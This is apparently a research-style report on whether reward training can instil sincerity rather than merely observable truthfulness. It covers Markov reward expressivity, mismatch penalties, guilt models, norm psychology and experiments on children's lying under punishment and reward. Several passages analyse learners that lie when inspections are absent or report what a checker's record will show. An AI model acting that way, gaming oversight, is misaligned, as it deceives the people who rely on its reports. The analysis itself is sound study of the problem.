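reward = payment − fine − c × (1 if report and belief differ, otherwise 0)

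Compared with an honest report, a lie then gains on average

1 − 5p − c

francs. Without the last term, lying pays whenever p is below one fifth, as it is whenever a reliable light in the corridor is off. If c is greater than 1, the total is negative even when p is zero, and checks can only lower it further. Honesty is therefore the best policy at any rate of checking. With a cost of 1.20 francs, a speaker who lies whenever the light is off loses 20 centimes each time.

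The threshold is 1 because that is the most a speaker can gain by lying in this version. On the original Zurich scale, a speaker who rolls a 6 gains 5 francs by reporting a 5, so without inspections only a cost of lying above 5 francs guarantees honesty. A speaker with a cost of 2.50 francs would lie after rolling a 6, a 1 or a 2, where the gain is at least 3 francs, and tell the truth after a 3, a 4 or a 5. On average, this speaker would lie after half of all rolls despite disliking it, and two thirds of the reports would be fives.

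The calculation also assumes that the inspector's record matches what the speaker saw. In the camera example from the first section, the speaker sees a 3 but knows that the record will show a 4. An honest report of 3 risks the fine, while a false report of 4 is safe and pays a franc more. Honesty is best only if c exceeds 1 + 5p, which is 2.50 francs when the inspector checks 30 percent of reports and 6 francs when the inspector checks them all. More checking raises this threshold because the inspector fines reports that differ from the record, even if they are honest.

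### What an ordinary reward can express

Most work on reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such a reward can capture. One way to define a task is as a set of acceptable policies. A reward captures the task if every acceptable policy earns more reward than every unacceptable one. In the stricter version, the acceptable policies must also earn equal reward.

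"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that some very simple tasks can't be captured by any Markov reward. In one, a learner passes through two states that offer the same two actions, and must choose each action exactly once. In another, a learner on a grid may pick any direction but must then keep moving in it.

Keeping a promise can have the same structure. Suppose a guest first promises to bring either bread or wine, then goes to a shop and buys one of them. The state in the shop is simply "in the shop", with no record of the promise. Let the rewards be a for promising bread, b for promising wine, c for buying bread and d for buying wine. The totals are:

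- promise kept: a + c or b + d
- promise broken: a + d or b + c

The two totals for keeping the promise add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two totals for breaking it. So keeping the promise can't earn more than breaking it in both cases, whatever the four numbers are. For example, a reward for buying bread also encourages a guest who promised wine to buy bread.

The difficulty disappears if the state includes the promise. "In the shop, having promised bread" and "in the shop, having promised wine" are then different states, and a reward of 1 for the matching purchase captures the norm. The older paper *Rewarding Behaviors* gives a general method for doing this. It attaches rewards to logical formulas about what has happened so far, and an algorithm adds to the state whatever information is needed to evaluate them. This can make the number of states very large. With six possible reports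 per roll, there are about 60 million possible sequences after ten rolls, so a reward that depends on the whole past can be very hard to learn from.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when a goal can take the form of a reward at all. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between lotteries over histories. If the preferences satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice, each history h has a numerical utility u(h). The reward for a new step t can then be the amount by which it raises the utility:

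reward for t after h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

This always works, but it may require remembering the entire history. For a Markov reward, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, that adding the same first step to two histories never reverses the preference between them. Promise-keeping breaks this axiom, because buying bread is better after one promise and worse after the other.

The state can include beliefs in the same way as promises. A perfect reasoner's beliefs depend only on its starting assumptions and observations, so a complete history would be enough to work them out. But a person who misreads a die has a belief that doesn't follow from what the die showed, so the state has to include the belief separately. Once it does, honesty is no harder to represent than promise-keeping, because the mismatch penalty is an ordinary Markov reward that compares one part of the state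 with the action. Belardinelli, León and Malvone give a related construction for learners that see only part of their surroundings, which turns problems with history-dependent rewards into equivalent Markov ones.

Another limit is a bigger problem for the question of whether a learner cares about a norm. Abel and colleagues show that no reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in a situation the learner never reaches. If the inspector never leaves the building, a speaker who would lie in the inspector's absence gets the same reward as one who wouldn't. Bowling and colleagues don't regard this as a failure of reward, because they define a goal by what actually happens, and both policies lead to the same events. But when people say someone cares about honesty, much of what they mean is how that person would act in circumstances that may never arise.

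Inexpressible tasks also occur outside specially constructed puzzles. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward. The proportion of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. This matters for a norm such as honesty, which people expect to hold in very different circumstances.

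### Norms that no gain can outweigh

As the previous section noted, a large enough gain outweighs any penalty. Continuity, one of the four standard axioms, rules out a norm that no gain can outweigh. It requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be an honest report that earns 5 francs, B an honest report that earns nothing, and C a lie. A speaker who won't accept any risk of lying for any amount of money would prefer B to every such gamble. But if the rewards are 5 for A, 0 for B and −1,000 for C, a gamble with a 99.6 percent chance of A and a 0.4 percent chance of C is better than B.

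This doesn't stop a reward from making honesty the best policy, as long as the cost of lying exceeds anything a lie could gain.

Engineers sometimes state a requirement as a constraint instead, so that the goal is to earn as much as possible while keeping some other quantity within a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can break the axioms too. Suppose no more than one report in ten may be false on average. Always lying breaks this rule, so it ranks below always being honest. But a lottery that picks the lying plan one time in ten and the honest plan otherwise meets the limit and earns more than honesty alone, so it ranks above honesty. Mixing each plan with honesty in the same proportions has reversed the preference between them, which the axiom of independence forbids.

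Several separate rewards can express more than a single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proved that they can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For the guest, two scores that must each stay at −1 or above are enough to rule out breaking a promise. The first score loses a point for promising bread and a point for buying wine. The second loses a point for promising wine and a point for buying bread. Breaking a promise would therefore bring one of the scores down to −2.

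This works only for guests who don't randomize. A guest who tosses one coin to choose the promise and another to choose the purchase averages exactly −1 on both scores while breaking half of all promises. Greater expressive power also has practical drawbacks. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and concluded that none was both the most expressive and easy to optimize with current methods.

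### Utilities that depend on beliefs

Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to model guilt, pride and disappointment. In ordinary game theory, a player's utility depends on what the players do. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological game theory in 1989, in which utility can also depend on what the players believe. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg later extended the theory to beliefs that change during play and used it to analyze guilt.

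A simple kind of guilt is the discomfort of giving someone less than they expected:

utility = own money − g × (what the other person expected − what they received)

The second term applies only when the other person receives less than they expected, and g measures how sensitive the player is to guilt. Players can't see each other's expectations, so they have to act on beliefs about them.

Suppose a partner in the die case receives whatever the speaker doesn't take from a total of 5 francs, there are no inspections, and g is 1.5.

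| Report | Speaker receives | Partner receives | Utility if the partner expects 3 | Utility if the partner expects 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |

If the speaker thinks the partner expects 3 francs, the best report is a 2, which leaves exactly 3, and if the speaker thinks the partner expects nothing, the best report is a 5, which leaves nothing. Either expectation is correct once the two share it. This is close to the usual definition of a social norm in game theory. *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms* (Sontuoso, 2024) describes such a norm as a stable pattern in which people prefer to conform and have correct beliefs about what others will do and consider appropriate.

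The speaker in the table isn't honest, though, because the calculation doesn't include the number on the die. A speaker who believes the partner expects 3 francs will report a 2 whether the roll was a 4 or a 1. This restraint, which an observer might admire, comes from concern about the partner's disappointment.

Guilt about deceiving someone comes closer to honesty. Suppose the guilt from a lie feels as bad as losing 2 francs multiplied by the chance that the listener believes it. A lie that gains 1 franc is then worth telling if the listener will probably disbelieve it, so the speaker lies to suspicious people and tells the truth to trusting ones. The mismatch cost is the same for both kinds of listener, because it depends on what the speaker believes.

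Some models include both kinds of concern. In Sontuoso's model, people decide which opinion to express by balancing a wish to be authentic against a need to appear to have the right values. The wish for authenticity works like a penalty for mismatch, while the concern for appearances depends on what the audience will conclude. In another model, people care about their image because they want either respect or approval, and these two motives can lead to opposite choices when personal values differ.

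Psychological game theory shows that a coherent decision-maker can care about beliefs, but it doesn't explain where that concern comes from. The speaker's guilt sensitivity of 1.5 is an assumption, and a learner who at first cared only about francs and fines would have to acquire that sensitivity.

### A reward the trainer cannot compute

A reward can be easy to write but impossible for a trainer to use because it depends on something the trainer can't observe. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a learner's own goals from goals that a designer has for the learner. In the second case, the reward has to be a function of what the designer observes. They allow for a designer who observes more than the learner does, but with honesty, the learner has information that the designer lacks.

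In the first section's example, a speaker misread a 4 as a 3 and reported a 4. That speaker should receive the mismatch penalty, but a speaker who read the 4 correctly and reported it should not. The inspector sees the same die and the same report in both cases, so any reward calculated from those two facts must be the same for both speakers, however complicated the formula.

Training from human feedback has the same limitation. Subramani and colleagues note that many reward-learning methods train a model that takes in a single step of behavior and returns a number. If the description of that step leaves out what the learner believed, the number can't depend on those beliefs, no matter how much the evaluators value honesty.

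The difference between penalizing inaccurate reports and penalizing dishonest ones depends on how often people's beliefs are wrong. People seldom misread dice, so for dice reports the two penalties would be almost the same. For witnesses who are honestly mistaken 30 percent of the time, penalizing inaccuracy would be a poor substitute for penalizing dishonesty. A 5-franc fine would cost them an average of 1.50 francs per checked statement even if they never lied. If they could guess what the inspector's record would show, they would lose less by reporting that than by saying what they believed.

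However, an external reward can favor honesty without measuring it. Statisticians have designed scoring rules that do this for forecasts. Suppose a forecaster states a probability x of rain and loses (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent expects to lose 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by stating 70 percent. Claiming 90 percent would raise the expected loss to 0.25, and claiming certainty would raise it to 0.30. Forecasters always minimize their expected loss by stating the probability they believe, even though the rule uses only the forecast and the weather.

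This method works only if someone eventually checks the outcome and the forecaster has no other stake in the answer. It can fail if a client pays extra for confident predictions. It also cannot be applied to statements that concern only the speaker's mind, such as "I regret what I did", because there is no outcome to check. A forecaster who does not care about honesty has as good a reason to follow the rule as one who values it.

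Abel and colleagues mostly set aside how a learner learns to follow a reward that captures a task. They tested one case, in which a standard model-free algorithm received a reward built from a set of acceptable routes across a small grid and quickly learned one of them. The test measured behavior, and they left for future work whether reward can also produce "the right kinds of attributes of cognition".

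The die case suggests one way it might. When choosing a report, the speaker knows only what they think they saw, not the true roll. If fines follow inaccurate reports, the speaker can predict them only by comparing the intended report with that belief. An external reward can therefore attach a negative stored value to a mismatch between belief and report, even though the trainer never observes the mismatch. The speaker in the previous section who could see no sign of a check learned such a value. But it is still a prediction about francs, so it won't last if the inspections end and the speaker keeps trying lies.

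## Psychological theories of why people follow norms

People often follow norms when they seem to have nothing to gain. Drivers tip at highway restaurants they will never visit again, and strangers return lost wallets with the cash still inside. If people did this only because they had learned to expect fines, they would stop once experience taught them that no fine was coming. Psychologists and philosophers have therefore looked for a more durable motive.

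### Norms as ultimate ends

In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2012, first published in 2006), Sripada and Stich argue that people follow norms as ultimate ends, and not only as a means to something else. They claim that people tend to comply even when they expect no payment, returned favor or better reputation, and when nobody is likely to notice a violation. They accept that people sometimes break norms and often have selfish reasons for keeping them. But they argue that people also have a separate motive to comply, which exists alongside selfish motives and is sometimes outweighed by them.

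In "A Framework for the Psychology of Norms", Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich propose two innate mechanisms. An acquisition mechanism detects signs that the local community has a norm, infers what the norm requires and passes the rule to an implementation mechanism. The implementation mechanism stores the rule, creates a motive to obey it, detects violations and creates a motive to punish them. The acquisition mechanism starts early in childhood and runs automatically. This would explain why every known society has norms, although their content varies widely. For example, the Semai of Malaysia forbid even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America allow people to settle disputes by violence.

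In this model, once a child has stored the rule against lying, the child is motivated to obey it for its own sake, so reward doesn't have to create the motive. A learner without the implementation mechanism might work out the same rule but have no motivation to follow it.

Sripada and Stich's best evidence comes from experimental economics. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 people into groups of four and gave each person 20 units of money to keep or invest. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each member of the group, including the investor, who therefore lost 0.6 units. Each person ended with 32 units if everyone invested everything and 20 if nobody invested, but a person who invested nothing while the others invested everything ended with 44. The players were anonymous and changed groups after each of six rounds, so they couldn't build a reputation. They still invested much more than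 purely self-interested people would.

In another version, players could pay 1 unit to take 3 units from another player. Over the six rounds, 84.3 percent of players punished at least once, and 34.3 percent did so five times or more. If a free rider behaved better after being punished, strangers in later groups would have benefited.

These results make it unlikely that players were calculating their gains within the experiment. But players may have been acting on habits from everyday life, where people who take advantage of a group often suffer for it. A model-free learner would bring the values it had learned there into the laboratory. A generous player might also invest because she wanted the others to have more money, without thinking about any norm. Sripada and Stich cite Daniel Batson's experiments on helping, which suggest that people sometimes want others to do well as an ultimate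 end. That is evidence against pure selfishness, but wanting to help someone is different from wanting to follow a norm.

The games also measure visible acts, so an investment counts as cooperation whatever the investor was thinking. Sripada and Stich define norms as rules about actions, although such a rule can refer to beliefs, as in "don't say what you believe is false". The acquisition mechanism would have to infer this rule from what a child can see and hear.

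Children can't learn norms from punishment alone, because they learn some norms before they have seen anyone break them. The psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards studied records of children's misbehavior in a Luo-speaking community in Kenya and a toddler classroom in Poughkeepsie, New York. She found that adults often gave explicit instructions, along with commands and threats. Instructions may be especially important for inner-state norms. An adult who can't tell what a child believes can still say "don't say it if you don't think it's true". A child who understands this has learned the right rule, even if the adult later punishes honest mistakes and misses lies.

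Sripada and Stich also suspect that people keep "two sets of books", with explicit moral beliefs in one part of the mind and the norms behind their automatic reactions in another. They admit the evidence is thin. If they are right, someone could firmly believe that sincerity matters yet feel uneasy only about false statements, whether or not they were lies. Asking people what they value would then reveal only their explicit beliefs.

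### Where the motive might come from

The implementation mechanism is supposed to create a motive, but the model doesn't specify what the motive consists of. Kelly describes four possibilities without choosing among them.

One theory is that the norm system attaches each rule to a basic emotion, such as anger, disgust or shame, which motivates people to follow the rule and punish those who break it. The evidence is stronger for punishment than for compliance. In one study that Sripada and Stich describe, low doses of sulpiride, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, reduced both anger and willingness to punish unfairness. But Sripada and Stich found no very persuasive evidence that emotions make people comply, and compliance is what matters for a speaker who rolls a die in private.

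If shame keeps that speaker honest, it is probably part of the primary reward that humans evolved. Shame about an undetected lie depends on what the liar knows, so it is what this report calls an inner-state reward. People's honesty would then be poor evidence about learners whose primary rewards are all external.

Kelly next considers whether the norm system draws on several sources, including desires, attitudes and the tendency to imitate. Young children readily copy adults, often including steps that serve no purpose. The motives to obey a norm and to enforce it could come from different sources. A designer could give a learner a drive to imitate using only external rewards, since rewarding it for matching someone's visible behavior doesn't require access to anyone's thoughts. But a child who copies an honest parent can copy only the words and the manner, because the child can't see the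 match between the parent's words and beliefs.

In another view, inspired by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues, emotions are built from something simpler, namely affect (roughly, how good or bad things feel) and perhaps a tendency to pick up other people's feelings. This view is the easiest to fit to a general reward learner, which already treats some things as better than others, though it is unclear whether a number in a value function counts as a feeling. Kelly says that researchers have only begun to apply the view to norms. A child who picked up her parents' feelings about lying might come to dislike it without being punished, though at first she would encounter those feelings mostly when her parents had noticed a lie.

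The last possibility is that the norm system has a motive of its own. Kelly models this on the philosopher Peter Carruthers's argument that curiosity is a basic motive directed at a question. An internalized norm might similarly be a basic motive directed at a command. Since commands can concern beliefs as well as actions, this view readily explains how someone could care about sincerity itself. It is also the least helpful to a learner with only external rewards, because the learner would already need a link between accepting a command and wanting to obey it. Kelly suggests testing the view by showing that no other emotion, desire or habit can account for the behavior.

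All four views hold that people follow internalized norms largely without deliberating. Kelly infers that people often have to restrain themselves to break such a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports research suggesting that breaking a promise may require self-control, though the details are unclear. But a strong habit could also take restraint to break, so the need for restraint doesn't show that a person cares about the norm.

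### Habits learned from reward

Morris and Cushman's habit theory needs no special norm system because it treats a norm as part of the stored value of an action. Some evidence suggests that people dislike certain acts apart from their results. In one experiment, participants performed pretend harms, such as hitting a plastic doll against a table or firing a fake gun at the experimenter. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar harmless movements. They knew that nobody would get hurt, so they seem to have been reacting to the act itself.

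Related studies asked people how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and about seeing a football player break a leg. Discomfort with the pretend stabbing strongly predicted whether they condemned harmful acts in moral dilemmas, even when the tasks were two years apart. Discomfort with the injury was a weak predictor at best. Probably few of the people who hesitated to fire the fake gun had ever shot anyone, so personal experience is unlikely to explain their aversion. Other research suggests that watching people and listening to instructions can also change stored values.

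An aversion of this kind seems to be an end in itself, because it isn't a means of getting or avoiding anything else. But people can feel it toward the wrong things. An actor who felt uneasy about speaking a false line on stage would be applying a habit of truthful speech where it doesn't belong, because no one in a theater takes the line as a sincere statement.

The habit theory can explain more if it includes mental acts. In some models of learning, choosing a subgoal counts as an action with its own stored value. "Get milk" has a high value for someone making coffee because choosing it has worked before. "Harm someone" might have a low value because choosing it usually leads to distress or a scolding. This could help explain why people object more to harming one person as a means of saving five than to causing the same harm as a side effect, since only the first requires choosing harm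 as a subgoal.

By the same process, "make George believe something false" could come to have a low value. This would be closer to a concern for sincerity than a dislike of false sentences would be. It would apply to the prisoner Ibbieta's accidentally true lie and to statements that are literally true but deliberately misleading. The value would still depend on how past deceptions had turned out, so a long run of successful lies could erase it.

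Colombo combines habit with inference. Before people can follow a norm, they have to recognize the situation they are in. Colombo proposes that the brain does this by Bayesian inference, working from simple sensory features up to social categories. A visitor to an unfamiliar country might at first think a place to eat is as likely to have table service as not. If someone comes over with a notepad in 90 percent of places with table service and 10 percent of places without it, seeing the notepad raises the probability of table service from 50 to 90 percent.

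The visitor then has to learn how much to tip. The staff respond to each tip with a cheerful or an angry goodbye, which works as a reward or a punishment. A model-based learner estimates the chance that a given action in a given situation will lead to a given result. When the result occurs, the learner updates the estimate T:

new T = T + η × (1 − T)

where η is the fraction of the error corrected. Suppose the visitor thinks a 15 percent tip has a 50 percent chance of producing a cheerful goodbye, and η is one fifth. After three cheerful goodbyes, the estimate rises to 60, then 68, then about 74 percent. With more experience, a model-free habit can take over, and the sight of the restaurant is enough to prompt the usual tip. Colombo draws a testable prediction from this, that people can comply with a norm without thinking about anyone's beliefs or expectations.

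Habit is enough for tipping, because the norm only requires people to leave money. Sincerity requires them to mean what they say, so habit isn't enough. Colombo defines social rewards as things like another person's expression, gesture or tone of voice. These depend on what the other person notices, so a convincing insincere compliment gets the same smile as a sincere one. Colombo also emphasizes that norms make people easier to predict, but someone who reliably flatters others can be as predictable as someone who is honest with them.

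The Bayesian part of the proposal gives the learner a way to represent other people's mental states. Caring whether one has deceived someone requires this ability, but it is just as useful for lying skillfully.

### An inherited norm system or a learned one

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks people inherit general learning processes and acquire the specialized part of their norm psychology from their culture. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) criticizes Sripada and Stich for defining norms as rules, because it is unclear what makes something in the head a rule. She starts instead from three kinds of behavior: complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on them.

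In Heyes's account, two sets of processes produce this behavior. The implicit ones are inherited, serve many purposes and exist in many species. The explicit ones are specific to norms, and children build them through social interaction from their developing abilities to reason and to think about other minds. Heyes calls this kind of mechanism a "cognitive gadget". Like reading, it is specialized and acquired from culture. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites Heyes as an example of "radical moral empiricism", the view that people acquire norms through general associative and reinforcement learning. That label fits the implicit processes better than the explicit ones.

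Young children's behavior is among the main evidence for an inherited system. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from how an adult did it, and six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish someone for dividing things unfairly between other people. But an ability can appear early because children start learning it early. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, children's understanding of normative language at a year and a half predicts how much they enforce norms a year later. This fits the idea that children build their norm psychology partly through conversation, although an inherited system that learned from speech could produce the same pattern.

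Commentary is the part of Heyes's theory most relevant to sincerity. People discuss whether an apology was heartfelt and whether a friend meant what she said. A child who joins in has to learn to think about inner states, and can then ask the same questions about herself. She could become an expert judge of sincerity without caring about it. But if stored values can attach to mental acts, the thought "I didn't mean that" might become unpleasant after someone's disapproval has followed it often enough. It would then be unpleasant even when nobody else knew she hadn't meant what she said.

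Combining Heyes's theory with the habit theory in this way is speculative, but it suggests how external rewards could produce something like a conscience. The discomfort might still fade if insincerity never again led to trouble. The liar could also avoid the discomfort by learning not to ask the question.

Other researchers, prominently Chudek and Henrich (2011), think evolution has given people a psychology specifically for norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people who quickly learned their group's norms could better cooperate and take part in its activities. Over many generations, culture therefore favored genes for learning and following norms. This body of theory also includes inherited tendencies to copy the majority and successful, high-status people.

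Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) modeled how the capacity to internalize norms might have evolved. Kelly notes that such models treat internalization as a matter of degree, with "oversocialized" people internalizing norms more fully than "undersocialized" ones. In the die case, oversocialized people would have a larger mismatch cost, as defined in the previous section, so it would take more money to make them lie.

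An evolved motive of this sort would show that selection by an external standard, survival and reproduction, can produce a learner who cares about inner states. But selection would have done so by changing the primary reward over many generations, which is different from external rewards producing the same concern within one learner's lifetime.

It is also uncertain whether selection would have favored sincerity or only the appearance of it. Someone who disliked only lies that others could detect would have kept a good reputation and benefited from the others. A dislike of all lies would have done better if people often misjudged which lies were safe, as the speaker with an unreliable warning light did, or if judging took more effort than the lies were worth.

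### Mixed and conditional motives

There may be no single motive for following norms. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, argue that many different processes maintain norms, and that these vary from norm to norm and from person to person. They start from "normative regularities", patterns of conformity that a community maintains through its members' responses. People may conform because they fear punishment or exclusion, want to belong, or find it convenient. Someone who gets jostled for standing still on an escalator may learn to keep walking on escalators without representing any rule. Most skiers stay on the marked runs because those are the easiest way to the lift and the parking lot, although anyone who leaves them may also get dirty looks or a mild scolding from the ski patrol.

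The definition is deliberately broad. Westra and Andrews accept that it covers Mormon crickets, which march in bands up to ten kilometers long because each cricket, in search of protein and salt, chases the one in front and flees the one behind. The definition can't distinguish people who care about sincerity from people who merely tell the truth, and it isn't meant to. Their pluralism implies that a person may follow different norms for different reasons. Someone could tip from habit, obey speed limits from fear and still care about being sincere.

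Westra and Andrews also review evidence about punishment that is relevant to what a reward learner could pick up. When judging punishment, people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies tend to consider what an offender intended. In many other populations, these judgments depend much less on intentions than on outcomes. Where people consider intentions, punishments give a child some information about the difference between a lie and a mistake, but adults have to guess the child's intention from what they can see.

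Suppose parents scold a child for 80 percent of the lies they discover and 20 percent of the honest mistakes. The child then has a reason to avoid saying false things, and an additional reason to avoid lying. But if the child can convince the parents that a lie was a mistake by saying "I got mixed up," the chance of a scolding falls from 80 to 20 percent. The parents therefore teach the child both to avoid lying and to pretend that lies were mistakes.

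The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains compliance with social norms in terms of expectations. In her theory, as Westra and Andrews summarize it, a social norm exists for people when they believe that those who matter to them follow a rule and think others should too. Under those conditions, they prefer to comply. This preference can turn a social dilemma into a problem of coordinating with others who share it, because someone who would rather cooperate as long as others do is no longer tempted to take advantage of them.

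Bicchieri's theory predicts behavior that a simple fear of fines would not explain. A conditional follower in the die experiment who learns that most other participants lied and saw nothing wrong with it may start lying, even though the inspections haven't changed. The earlier honesty could still have been sincere, since a person can value sincerity among people who return it and see little point in it among liars. But the theory is better at explaining when people want to comply than what they care about. A conditional follower might want to say what they believe, or only to make reports that others would accept as honest.

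Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022), in *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, points out that people often regard moral norms, unlike Bicchieri's social norms, as unconditional. He also expects most motivation to mix intrinsic and instrumental reasons, and suggests measuring the mixture by how much compliance depends on outside rewards. Suppose two speakers report die rolls honestly 95 percent of the time when inspections are possible. When inspections stop, one is still honest 90 percent of the time and the other only 40 percent. On this measure, the first speaker is more intrinsically motivated. But the measure counts only reports, so a speaker who reads out the die from ingrained habit would get the same score as one who would be ashamed to lie.

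## Experiments on reward, punishment and honesty in people

Fear of a penalty and concern for a norm can produce the same behavior while the penalty applies. To tell the two motives apart, psychologists have given children a reason to behave well, removed it, and later observed how they behaved. Economists have paid adults according to reports that nobody can check.

### Threats that wear off

In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), the psychologist Jonathan Freedman told young schoolboys, one at a time, that it was wrong to play with a toy robot, which was by far the most attractive toy in the room. He warned some of them, but not the others, that if they did, he would be very angry and would have to do something about it. When he left the room, hardly any boy in either group touched the robot. Several weeks later, a different experimenter, who said nothing about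 the threat, gave the boys another chance to play with the same toys. A clear majority of the threatened boys now played with the robot, but only about a third of the others did.

Freedman had predicted that the mild threat would have the longer-lasting effect. He based this on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when they act against their wishes without a good enough reason. The severe threat gave boys an excellent reason to leave the robot alone, but a mildly threatened boy had only a weak one, and could ease his discomfort by deciding that he didn't much want to play with it. If a threat worked only by lowering the expected value of an act, the effect of the severe threat should have lasted at least as long as that of the mild one. In a comparison condition, Freedman stayed in the room so that the boys weren't resisting temptation by themselves,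 and the strength of the threat made little difference weeks later.

Losing interest in a robot would keep a boy from playing with it in secret just as well as respect for a rule would. A textbook chapter, *changing attitudes by changing behavior*, describes an earlier experiment in which children rated a toy before and after a harsh or mild threat. After the mild threat, they liked the forbidden toy less than they had at the start.

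Mark Lepper's *Dissonance, Self-Perception, and Honesty in Children* (1973) gives better evidence of a broader change. A few weeks after resisting a forbidden toy, children played an unrelated game in which they could win a prize only by falsifying their scores. Those who had resisted the toy under a mild threat cheated less than those who had resisted under a severe one. Losing interest in the toy can't explain this difference. Children who behave well with little external reason may come to see themselves as well-behaved and act accordingly.

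### Punishment and concealment

Hardly any of Freedman's boys had done anything wrong, so they had no need to lie. In *A Punitive Environment Fosters Children's Dishonesty* (2011), Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee studied what happens after a child has broken a rule. They tested 84 three- and four-year-olds from two private schools in the same West African neighborhood. According to the University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011), teachers at one school routinely beat children with a stick, slapped their heads or pinched them in public, for offenses as small as forgetting a pencil. The other school used time-outs, scolding and visits to the principal's office.

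An experimenter who had grown up locally asked each child not to peek at a toy, then left the room. Most children at both schools peeked. When the experimenter asked whether they had, nearly all the peekers from the punitive school lied, compared with just over half of those from the other school. The experimenter then asked what the toy was. The liars from the punitive school were better at keeping up the lie, for example by naming the wrong toy or pretending not to know. They were about as convincing as six- and seven-year-old liars in other studies.

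The higher rate of lying could arise just because the children expect a worse punishment for peeking. They need not have learned anything about lying, even though the result looks like an example of Byrnes's argument, with punishment teaching children to avoid getting caught. Suppose lying causes a child 2 units of discomfort, whoever hears the lie, and gives an even chance of escaping punishment. If the punishment for peeking is a scolding that causes 1 unit, lying reduces the expected punishment by half a unit, which is less than the discomfort of lying. If it is a beating that causes 5 units, lying reduces the expected punishment by 2.5 units, which is more. Two children who dislike lying equally would therefore behave differently at the two schools.

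The children's skill in answering follow-up questions is better evidence of learning, because a frightened child may badly want to hide the truth but still has to realize that naming the toy will reveal it. But Talwar and Lee tested the children only once, so they couldn't observe the skill developing. Children might have picked it up from classmates or from practice at home.

A comparison of two schools also can't separate the effect of discipline from other differences between them. Parents chose these schools, and parents who choose a school that beats children may hit their own children more often. The schools may also have differed in their teachers and pupils. Testing more children wouldn't solve this problem, because there was only one school of each kind. The shared neighborhood and local experimenter do remove some possible explanations. *Spare the rod and develop the child* (University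 of Toronto, 2011) reports that, of children at two private West African schools, those at the one using corporal punishment did worse on tests of planning, abstract thinking and delaying gratification. If the same was true of the children who peeked, general cleverness is an unlikely explanation for their better lies.

A later experiment by Talwar's group varied whether children expected punishment. *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (2015) used the same temptation with 372 children aged four to eight. A hidden camera recorded them. According to McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn’t work*, 251 of them peeked, and about two thirds of those lied about it. Before asking the children whether they had peeked, the experimenters told some that telling the truth would make the experimenter happy, and others that they would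 feel happy with themselves if they told the truth. Some children also expected punishment for peeking.

Children who heard that the truth would make the experimenter happy told it more often than those who heard no appeal. The appeal to children's own standards worked better when they didn't expect punishment. So a threat can weaken an appeal to conscience within a few minutes, too little time for a habit of concealment to form. The result is weaker evidence of which children cared about honesty, because pleasing the experimenter and feeling pleased with oneself are both rewards for a visible confession.

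Studies of families follow children for longer but can't assign them to different parents. The National University of Singapore (NUS, 2026) describes a study of 302 families with children aged seven to nine. Harsh punishment, such as slapping and spanking, at age seven predicted more lying and cheating at age eight. But deceptive behavior at eight also predicted harsher punishment at nine, so each may increase the other. Shared genes may also help explain the link, because an impulsive parent may both hit more and have a more impulsive child.

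Similar caution applies to the findings in *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* (Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues, 2022). Among 196 children aged 9 to 11, those with rejecting parents were more likely to lie. Children who better understood that people can interpret the same thing differently also cheated and lied more.

### Prizes for what children already do

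Rewards can also weaken a motive. The best-known demonstration is *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973), by Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett. They chose 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate with a gold seal and ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise afterward, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, they put the pens back in the classroom without offering a reward. Children who had expected a certificate spent about 9 percent of their free time drawing, compared with about 17 percent for those who had received nothing and 18 percent for those who had received a surprise certificate.

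The surprise group is important because these children had drawn and received the same certificate. If the prize had simply satisfied them or made drawing boring, their interest should have fallen too. The usual explanation is that a child who draws in order to get a prize comes to see drawing as a means to it. Psychologists call this the undermining effect, or the overjustification effect. (Lang and colleagues use "overjustification" in a different sense.)

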